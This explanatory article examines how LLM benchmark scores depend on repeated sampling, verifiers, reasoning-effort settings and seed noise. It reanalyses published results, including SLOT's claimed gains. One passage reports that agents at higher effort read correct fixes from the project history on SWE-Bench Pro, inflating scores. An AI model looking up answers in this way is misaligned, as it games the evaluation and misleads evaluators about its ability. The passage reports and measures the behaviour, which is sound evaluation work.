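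The tests were unreliable. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the test suite could give different results for the same code, so extra attempts also meant more chances of a lucky pass. The programming contest tests had the opposite fault. For 35 of 122 problems, they rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

On MATH, which has no test suite to check answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct often produced a correct answer that was not then selected. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing a final answer: a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off by about 100 samples, and the best improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% between 100 and 10,000 samples.

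Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to the easier word problems in GSM8K and judged over 90% of it to be valid. This suggests that the rare correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses, and that a better verifier could have recognised them.

### What a vote can recover

With enough samples, a majority vote returns the model's most common answer, even if that answer makes up less than half of the samples. In the 100-question example, the vote is correct at a success rate of 0.3 if the other 70% of the answers are scattered, but wrong at a success rate of 0.45 if 50% of the answers are the same false answer.

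Voting greatly improved the scores of early models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a gain from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K with 40 samples from Google's PaLM-540B. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds smaller gains for two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised the average score of the Qwen model from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of the Llama model from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it reduced the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the problems for Qwen and 66% for Llama. The averages still rose because the improvements tended to be large, up to 70 points on one problem, while many of the other problems already had a low chance of a correct answer.

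The same thing happens in the 100-question example. Thirty questions rise from a 30% chance of success to 100%, and thirty others fall from 10% to zero. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) recommends that benchmark tables show these two groups separately. Taking fewer samples can't fix the problem, because it makes the vote noisier without changing which answer the model gives most often.

Adding votes can also raise a score at first and then lower it. On a test of two-option questions, for example, a model might have a success rate of 0.8 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half. One vote gives an average score of 62.5%. Eleven votes give about 68%, because the model now gets almost all of the easier half right and does only slightly worse on the harder half. With thousands of votes, the score falls to 50%. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) works out which mixtures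 of difficulty produce such curves, and shows that in theory a curve can change direction infinitely many times. An evaluator who tests only one number of votes can't tell whether more votes would raise or lower the score.

Training models to reason at length changes how much they gain from voting. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares one sample with a vote over eight. On problems the study treats as in-domain, voting added 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models and 3.5 for others. Most of this difference arises because the reasoning models already scored about 95% and had little room to improve. On less familiar problems, the reasoning models gained more from voting than the others did. But in all ten comparisons, reasoning shrank the set of problems that a vote can decide. When a reasoning model is wrong, its samples more often agree on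 the same wrong answer.

### What a verifier can recover

A verifier judges each candidate separately, so it can accept a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples. A proof checker for formal mathematics is close to ideal because it almost never accepts a false proof. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs, can miss mistakes, and so can a language model acting as a judge.

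Those misses put a limit on the gain. Let f be the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and suppose it accepts every correct answer. Out of a large number of samples, a fraction p are correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. If the software submits one of the accepted answers at random, it is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

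With p = 0.1 and f = 0.1, this is 0.1 / 0.19, or 53%. Drawing more samples adds right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion, so it can't raise this figure above 53%.

Iyengar also derives the success rate for a limited number of samples N. Writing s for the share of all samples that the verifier accepts, here 0.19, the formula is

(p / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the probability that the verifier has accepted anything yet. In this example, success is 10% with one sample, 34% with five, 46% with ten and 52% with twenty. Another million samples would add less than one percentage point, while improving the verifier to f = 0.01 would raise the ceiling to 92%. If the verifier also rejects some correct answers, p in these formulas becomes the smaller share of samples that are both correct and accepted, which lowers the ceiling.

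*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed this ceiling on real programs. The researchers used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, for which others had written much more thorough tests. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then used the thorough tests to check whether those solutions were correct. For each model they generated at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Among accepted solutions, those by weaker models were more often wrong. For several weak models, accepted solutions were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could close the gap. In one task, which asks for the positive numbers in a list, a faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

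They also tested a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct program, deducts 4 for an accepted but faulty one and gives 0 for giving up. Under this rule, the best policy for all four models tested was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computation was free. Easy tasks yield an accepted solution in the first few attempts. The remaining tasks are harder, and a solution that finally passes is more likely to be faulty. This effect came largely from tasks with poor tests and appeared much more slowly for some models than for others.

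In 2026 Iyengar reanalysed these data and found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. These figures seem to contradict Stroebl and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that are accepted. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are subtler. If the strong model were right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, then at these acceptance rates about 97% of the strong model's accepted programs would be right, against 88% of the weak model's. An evaluator therefore has to measure the verifier's error rate again for each new model.

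Asking several judges doesn't necessarily lower that error rate, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar used answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and verdicts from eight language models. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of the eight judges, and replacing one verdict with the majority of nine verdicts changed the final score by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same change added 4.8 points with 64 candidate answers. Another selector, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers, did much better than the judges on MATH-500 (up to 93%, against about 81%) but worse than a single judge on GPQA.

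A verifier can lower scores when there are few candidates. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of an older software benchmark, a coding agent that made one attempt per problem solved 32.5% of the problems when it always submitted that attempt, and 25.1% when it submitted only if a language model approved. The score fell because the model rejected some correct attempts and the agent had no others to submit.

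### Scores that need no answer key

If a verifier checks the model's answers in the 100-question example, and accepts all the correct ones and a tenth of the wrong ones, the following scores are possible.

| How the answer is chosen | Score | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48% | Nothing more |
| Vote over very many attempts | 70% | Answers that software can compare |
| Verifier, ten attempts | 78% | The verifier |
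| Verifier, unlimited attempts | 80% | The verifier |
| Any correct answer in ten attempts counts | 89% | The answer key or a perfect verifier |

Voting works for answers that are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but not for essays or long programs, which rarely match word for word. Users can run a verifier only on some tasks. A mathematician who has stated a theorem formally can use a proof checker, and a programmer can write tests. But a benchmark's hidden tests are part of its answer key, so an evaluator who uses them to pick the best of ten attempts is reporting pass@10.

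Pass@k can still be useful. Someone trying to break into a computer system usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, so they don't need a separate verifier. Researchers also use pass@k to study what further training has added to a model. But it greatly overstates how well a model will do when an ordinary user asks a question once.

### Longer reasoning within one attempt

A model can also use extra tokens to continue one attempt instead of starting again. It can check a calculation, find a contradiction or try another approach, and each step can build on the last. OpenAI's o1 made this approach popular in 2024. OpenAI said it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and the model's scores rose as it reasoned for longer. DeepSeek's R1 then reached similar performance with methods that DeepSeek published.

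Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to get the same behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on only 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. They controlled the length of its reasoning with a technique they named budget forcing. If the model reached the limit, the software inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, so that the model had to answer. If the model ended its reasoning too early, the software replaced that marker with "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the word after the "Wait" and corrects its answer to three.

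Forced continuation raised the score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%. That is two more of the 30 problems, too few to show much by themselves. Forcing the model to continue twice added two points on GPQA Diamond and nothing on MATH-500. As a control, the team made the model continue twice without adding any word. The AIME score didn't improve, and the MATH-500 score fell from 93.0% to 90.2%. The gains flattened after six continuations, and too many continuations could send the model into repetitive loops.

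Muennighoff and colleagues take their results as support for the view that longer reasoning is more effective than voting, because 64 votes by the original Qwen model could not match the new one. But the new model had received extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the tokens were spent. (In agent tasks, dividing a budget between one long attempt and several short ones raises further questions.)

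A later test suggests that the "Wait" technique helps only if the model has learned in training to make good use of extra compute. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a small Qwen3.5 model that had been trained with a fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens. The model had to continue up to four times, with room for 64,000 tokens. It used the extra tokens, but its accuracy did not resume the rise that more reasoning normally produces.

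### One model at two prices

OpenAI's o3 is a well-known example of how much a score can depend on spending. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC puzzles, tested a preview version on 100 non-public tasks at two levels of compute that OpenAI chose. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, these runs cost $26 and $4,560 per task, compared with about $5 per task when people had solved such tasks.

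The extra 11.8 points in this result came from making about 170 times as many attempts and somehow combining them, although people often cite it as evidence for longer reasoning. The cheaper run used 33.5 million tokens and the more expensive one 5.7 billion, but both averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so individual attempts were about equally long. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 guided its search.

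Scores depended on the version of o3 as well as on spending. OpenAI had trained the preview version on 75% of ARC's public training tasks. In April 2025 it released a different version, which scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort on the same kind of puzzle. At high effort, the model returned too few answers for ARC Prize to score it reliably. The tasks it finished were probably the easier ones, so scoring only those would have inflated its score. o3's score on ARC could therefore be given as anything from 41% to 87.5%.

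### Effort settings

By 2026 most leading models have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that users can change without editing the prompt. Developers implement this setting differently, so "high" on one model has no fixed relation to "high" on another. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods: OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its instructions, Qwen3's software cuts off reasoning at a limit, and Kimi K3 was penalised during training for exceeding a token budget.

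*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page on its September 2026 model, lists five reasoning levels, from low to max. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results at each level and with reasoning switched off. ARC-AGI-3 is a newer benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Artificial Analysis gives the model's Intelligence Index score and time per task at the five levels.

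| Effort | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness (total cost) | ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness (total cost) | Intelligence Index | Minutes per index task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | not listed | not listed |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 55 | 8.0 |
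| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 55 | 9.4 |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 57 | 19.2 |

On the Intelligence Index, moving from low to medium effort takes about twice the time and adds nine points, while moving from extra high to max also doubles the time but adds only two. On ARC-AGI-3, using the standard harness (the scaffold that connects the model to the games), the model scores 45 points higher at max effort than at low effort, but it also scores higher with no reasoning than at low effort. Max effort is also the cheapest setting, presumably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves.

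The harness affects the score even more than the effort setting does. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The provider's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, which raises the score at low effort from 17.5% to 98.0%. When the model has access to its earlier reasoning, effort hardly affects the score.

Other 2026 results also show that effort can matter about as much as the choice of model. *GIM* (2026) puts models and effort levels on a common ability scale. Going from low to high effort moved GPT-5.4 up by 0.62 units and Claude 4.6 Opus by 0.92, which is comparable to the distance between two frontier models. On the simplest such scale, a gain of 0.92 raises a 50% chance of success to about 72%. The gains from low to medium effort were largest on spatial, procedural and quantitative problems.

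Longer reasoning barely raises scores on some tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a visual test with 85 items, GPT-5.5 went from 2.4% without reasoning to 10.6% at extra high effort, a gain of about seven items for nearly a hundred times the cost. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement. The models failed to extract the right details from the image, and more reasoning couldn't recover them. On *Chartography* (2026), a test of reading professional charts, raising the score from about 40% to 45% multiplies the cost several times.

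Raising an agent's reasoning effort can also make it look up answers more often, which changes what the benchmark measures. Sun and colleagues ran eight models on the original SWE-Bench Pro, where the project's history can contain the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. When the team removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Without that check, an evaluator would have credited the extra reasoning for answers the agent had looked up.

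A user can choose a higher effort setting without an answer key, so anyone who pays for it and has a similar scaffold can get these scores in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues found that models could not reliably pick the best level for each question from the task description. Starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest after a failure did work, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cutting the cost by 17%. But this method relied on the benchmark's own grading to identify failed first attempts, and part of the gain came simply from having a second attempt.

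### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A model can fail tasks at higher reasoning effort that it solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but lost eight, so its score fell from 76 to 73 of 89. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per effort level. When they repeated runs on a different benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance, so this example doesn't prove that the extra reasoning did harm.

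Stronger evidence comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which used trivial counting questions designed for the purpose and filled with distractions. A typical question says that you have an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% when it reasoned at length. In its written reasoning, it returned to the irrelevant numbers and tried to use them. When the distractions were code snippets, longer reasoning also lowered Opus 4's accuracy but raised OpenAI o3's.

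The experiments varied reasoning length in two ways. In one, the team asked for a particular amount of reasoning, which comes close to testing whether length itself causes errors. In the other, they let the model answer each question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in this second comparison, but it showed no such drop when the team set the budget. The second comparison is weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a model that has gone wrong may write more as it struggles. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the same effect in s1. When they kept only answers below a given length, raising the limit lowered accuracy, apparently because the short answers were those that had started on the right track.

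These failures are not typical of benchmarks. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, and had to build tasks to expose it. In another of their tasks, models predicting students' grades relied increasingly on plausible but irrelevant factors as they reasoned. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

On ordinary benchmarks, a milder problem is that models keep reasoning after they have found the answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that is only wasteful from reasoning that replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured accuracy at successive points in the reasoning of six models. By the end, accuracy was between 5.6 and 13.4 points below its peak, though most of the later steps changed nothing.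 The peak is partly due to luck, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true accuracy. To stop there, a user would also need to know which of the model's intermediate answers was right.

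## Can one run or a few seeds show that a method works?

Part of any benchmark score is luck. If a model solves 19 of the 30 AIME problems in one run and 22 in the next, its score rises by ten percentage points even though the model has not changed. A researcher who adds a new method between two such runs can easily mistake the difference for an effect of the method.

### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

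Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The sample may happen to contain many questions that suit the model, and the model may also answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. For a single run through n questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error covers both kinds of luck:

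SE = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the model's average score over the whole pool. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points on AIME's 30 questions, 3.6 on GPQA Diamond's 198 and 1.6 on a test with 1,000. About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true average, or 18 points on AIME.

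Two models with this standard error can behave very differently. Suppose one always solves the same 15 AIME problems and always fails the other 15. Its score is the same on every run, but it might solve 12 or 18 of next year's problems. Another model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. Its score varies from run to run, and averaging enough runs brings it arbitrarily close to 50%.

Real models lie somewhere in between. Let V_q be the variance of the model's success rates p_i across questions, and V_a the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which is the variance of a single answer. If the score is an average over K runs, then

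Var(score) = (V_q + V_a / K) / n

More runs reduce only the part of the variance that comes from the answers. In Miller's example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V_q is 1/12 and V_a is 1/6. This gives the following standard errors, in percentage points.

| Runs averaged | 30 questions, luck in answers only | 30 questions, both kinds | 198 questions, luck in answers only | 198 questions, both kinds |
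|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

After ten runs, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and only a longer test can reduce it. Treating 64 runs of 30 questions as 1,920 separate questions would wrongly give a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 5.4. Treating related questions as independent also makes the standard error too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the one from the simple formula.

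Some evaluators set the temperature to 0 to get a steadier score. Miller advises against this because it can turn luck in the answers into luck in the questions. Suppose a model's success rates on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, it always gets half of the questions right and the other half wrong. V_a falls to zero, but V_q triples to 1/4, and extra runs no longer help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code. Luck in the questions dominated at temperature 0.2 and luck in the answers at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Temperature 0 also works poorly for reasoning models. DeepSeek avoided it for R1 because it caused more repetition and made scores vary a lot between versions of the model.

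Many published error margins reflect only how much scores vary between runs. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench for this. Such a margin is appropriate when only the particular questions matter, as with a list of famous unsolved problems, but it is too narrow for most benchmarks, where the questions stand in for a broader ability.

### Comparing two methods question by question

If two methods take different tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores is sqrt(SE_A² + SE_B²). If they take the same test, a researcher can do better by subtracting one method's result from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error from these differences. Questions that are hard for one method are usually hard for the other, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Suppose each method has one run, and the new method turns b wrong answers into right ones and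 c right answers into wrong ones. Then

SE of the gain = (1/n) · sqrt(b + c − (b − c)² / n)

Pairing the questions only requires keeping each model's result for each question. It doesn't remove the randomness in the models' answers, so it works best combined with averaging over many runs. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks. If each model is run once and the questions aren't paired, the scores must differ by 11 points to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Either pairing the questions or averaging many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

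Wang measured these effects for more than 100,000 pairs of models. When both models were compared on the same questions, luck in the answers was usually larger than luck in the questions, so averaging helped a lot. Averaging helps most when the two systems are closely related, such as a model with and without a test-time method. In one comparison of two training methods that started from the same model, luck in the answers was about six times luck in the questions. Averaging five neighbouring training checkpoints raised the gain from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

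The same data support a rule of thumb for published results that give only totals. With one run per model, the standard error of a paired difference is about sqrt(p(1 − p) / n), the same as for a single score. Wang explains this with a model in which half of a score's variance comes from the choice of questions and half from randomness in the answers. When two similar models answer the same questions, the variance from the questions cancels and the variance from the answers doubles.

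A test can also be too small to detect a real improvement. Miller calculates the smallest true difference that a comparison would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. For 198 questions, this is 12.9 points with one run per model and 6.8 with ten. (Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5 because the worked example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 instead of 1/12.) For 30 questions, it is 33 points with one run and 17 with ten. Comparisons between closely related methods would detect somewhat smaller differences, because Miller assumes a correlation of only 0.5 between the two models' success rates.

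### Nine models and twenty seeds

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary between seeds. They ran nine open reasoning models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, 20 times each with different seeds on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 questions) and MATH-500. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the two small tests, AIME and AMC.

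The upper figure probably describes the gap between the best and worst runs, because thirty independent right-or-wrong answers can't produce a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. In the paper's later results with ten seeds, the same nine models have standard deviations of 3.2 to 7.7 points on AIME 2024. This is still a lot of variation, since with a standard deviation of 6 points, two runs of the same model typically differ by two problems.

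Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests at least ten times and reporting the mean and standard deviation. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.9 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2.7 points. Even with ten runs, a gain on the same 30 problems has to exceed about 5 points to be distinguishable from random variation in the model's answers.

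The team also found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average score by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, moved it by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but more variation between runs. The team therefore advises researchers to find the best temperature and top-p for each model and then keep them fixed across tests.

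Even after averaging over seeds, AIME scores also varied across five computing clusters with different graphics processors, by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The rounding differences described earlier are a plausible cause. But perhaps half of the largest gap is due to chance, because if these were ten-run averages, five of them would typically span about 4 points on identical hardware. Switching between two evaluation programs left one model's score at 26.6% and changed another's from 22.2% to 17.7%, though with only three seeds this may also be chance.

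Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested recent models in one standard setup, with ten seeds on AIME and three on MATH-500. The first row below shows DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the other rows show models made from it by further reinforcement learning. Scores are mean percentages, plus or minus the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
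| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

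The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%. In the retest, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that neither the Open-RS models nor STILL-3 improved significantly on the original. Light-R1, a similar project with a 7-billion-parameter model, didn't improve significantly either (53.0% against 52.3% on AIME 2024). Only DeepScaleR improved robustly, while II-Thought and FastCuRL made modest gains that mostly didn't carry over to AIME 2025.

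The verdict on STILL-3 seems too strict, because the standard deviations in the table are for single runs, and an average of ten runs is much more precise. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real for those 30 problems. On AIME 2025, however, the gain was only 1.7 points.

A clearer example is Oat-Zero, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. It raised the model's average score from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024, but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025. Running more seeds on the 2024 problems would not have revealed this difference. Hochlehnert and colleagues see it as a sign of overfitting, meaning that researchers had tuned their methods to a familiar test. Larger gains did carry over to the 2025 problems. OpenThinker, which was trained on reasoning written out by a stronger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0%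 on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from.

Stronger models vary about as much. When Microsoft evaluated its Phi-4-reasoning models in 2025, it ran each model 50 times on AIME 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored anywhere from 30% to 70%, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 70% to 100%. Even averages of five runs could differ by 5 to 10 points for the same model. Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 78.0% and o3-mini at high effort 82.5%, with standard deviations of just under 5 points. If their runs follow a bell curve, Phi-4-reasoning-plus would match or beat o3-mini in about a third of single-run comparisons. It would almost never lose to the 70B model, which averaged 51.5%, so one run is enough to show a gap that large.

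Methods that train a model add another source of random variation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the training seed. The three resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point gap was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or training recipe, and they estimated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per version. Running one trained model many times doesn't reveal this variation. SLOT starts its vector at zero for every prompt, so it avoids this problem, but a method such as TTRL, which trains on randomly sampled answers, may produce a different model each time.

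### Reporting the best run

If a researcher runs a method several times and reports only the highest score, that score will usually overstate the method's true mean. When scores follow a bell curve, the best of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true mean, the best of five 1.16, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of twenty 1.87. With a standard deviation of 6 points, as on AIME, reporting the best of five runs adds about 7 points on average, and reporting the best of twenty adds about 11.

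This also happens when nobody intends to choose a lucky run. A team may try several prompts, temperatures or training checkpoints and keep the one with the best test score, or it may stop experimenting once a result looks good. Some of the options may really be better, but picking the highest score also favors lucky results. The comparison is especially unfair if the new method gets twenty attempts and the baseline gets one.

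The remedy is to select the best setting or checkpoint on one set of questions and report its score on another, or at least to rerun it with new seeds and exclude the run that led to its selection. Microsoft selected the final checkpoint of Phi-4-reasoning-plus by its score on AIME 2024, so its AIME 2025 results are safer to quote. In the gpt-oss-120b experiments described earlier, such reruns eliminated the best new setting's lead.

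### SLOT's gains on AIME and GPQA Diamond

*SLOT*, which fits a small vector to each prompt, reports results for twelve models on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Every AIME score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, so each score probably comes from a single run.

With SLOT, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B rose from 63.33% to 73.33% on AIME, a gain of three problems. The standard error of the baseline score is 8.8 points. On GPQA Diamond, the same model rose from 65.66% to 68.69%, a gain of six questions, with a standard error of 3.4 points. These gains are 1.1 and 0.9 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance by Wang's rule of thumb.

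*SLOT* reports only total scores, not how many answers changed in each direction. Even in the most favourable case, where three AIME answers went from wrong to right and none went the other way, an exact test would not find the gain significant, because three coin tosses all land on the same side 25% of the time. Six changes in the same direction on GPQA Diamond would be more convincing, at 3%. But that pattern is very unlikely, because under Wang's model, two runs of an unchanged model at this level would give different results on about 45 of the 198 questions.

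The results for all twelve models are harder to explain by luck in the answers alone. With SLOT, eleven models scored higher on AIME and one scored the same, and together they solved 23 more problems out of 360. If SLOT had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, the probability that all eleven changes would be rises would be about 1 in 2,000.

But the twelve models were all tested on the same 30 AIME problems. If SLOT's tendency to lengthen answers happens to help on two or three of them, most of the models' scores will rise together, and a different set of problems might show no gain. The models are also related, since six of them were trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 outputs. The average gain was 6.4 points on AIME, 2.9 on GPQA Diamond (ten rises and two falls) and 0.45 on MATH-500 (eight rises and three falls). Some models had little room to improve on MATH-500,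 but the six that scored between 43% and 77% without SLOT gained only 0.4 points on average.

Another explanation is that the baselines were too low. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes sampling 64 answers per question on both AIME and GPQA Diamond, at a temperature of 0.6. The table compares DeepSeek's averages for the six related models with SLOT's results, in per cent.

| R1-Distill model | AIME 2024: SLOT's baseline | DeepSeek's average | With SLOT | GPQA Diamond: SLOT's baseline | DeepSeek's average | With SLOT |
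|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 26.7 | 28.9 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 50.0 | 55.5 | 56.7 | 51.0 | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 66.7 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 60.1 | 59.1 | 61.6 |
| Qwen-32B | 70.0 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 64.6 |
| Llama-8B | 36.7 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 51.5 |
| Llama-70B | 63.3 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 68.7 |

All six of SLOT's AIME baselines are below DeepSeek's averages. SLOT's average gain on these models is 8.3 points over its own baselines but 2.7 points over DeepSeek's averages, which is less than one problem. The largest gain in the table, from 36.7% to 50.0% for Llama-8B, disappears when measured against DeepSeek's average.

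Other repeated measurements point the same way. Hochlehnert and colleagues report ten-run averages on AIME 2024 for four of SLOT's twelve models. Without adaptation, these models averaged 28.7%, 52.3%, 11.3% and 20.7%. With SLOT, they scored 30.0%, 56.7%, 10.0% and 20.0%, which is only 0.9 points higher on average. Microsoft's five runs of the 70B model averaged 69.3%. By chance, all six baselines would be low only about 1 time in 64, so a shared fault in how the baselines were run may also have contributed.

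The same check is more favorable to SLOT on GPQA Diamond. The baselines are slightly higher than DeepSeek's averages overall, and all six adapted scores exceed those averages by about 1.5 to 3.5 points. SLOT may have a small real effect, but differences in prompts and software can change scores by more than that. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B* lists 56% for the 70B model on GPQA Diamond, almost ten points below SLOT's baseline. *SLOT* presents its 68.69% as a record for open models of this size, but such a record depends heavily on the evaluation setup.

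*SLOT* also tested 20 combinations of learning rate and number of steps on AIME 2024, using the 1.5B model. Scores ranged from 23.33% to 40.00%, against a baseline of 26.67%. The paper reports that most combinations beat the baseline and concludes that SLOT is fairly insensitive to its settings. But luck could produce nearly the same range. Given Hochlehnert and colleagues' mean of 28.7% and standard deviation of 4.8 points for this model, the best of 20 unadapted runs would typically score about 38%, and the best and worst would be about 18 points apart. The gap in SLOT's test was just under 17 points.

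The main results use three steps and presumably the default learning rate of 0.01, not the setting that scored 40%. Reporting that 40% as SLOT's score would have meant selecting the best run on the test itself. *SLOT* doesn't explain the choice of defaults, however, and its tables disagree on how the 1.5B model scores with them. The main table lists 30.00%, while the table of settings lists 26.67%, the same as without SLOT. The difference is only one test problem, but it accounts for the model's entire reported gain.

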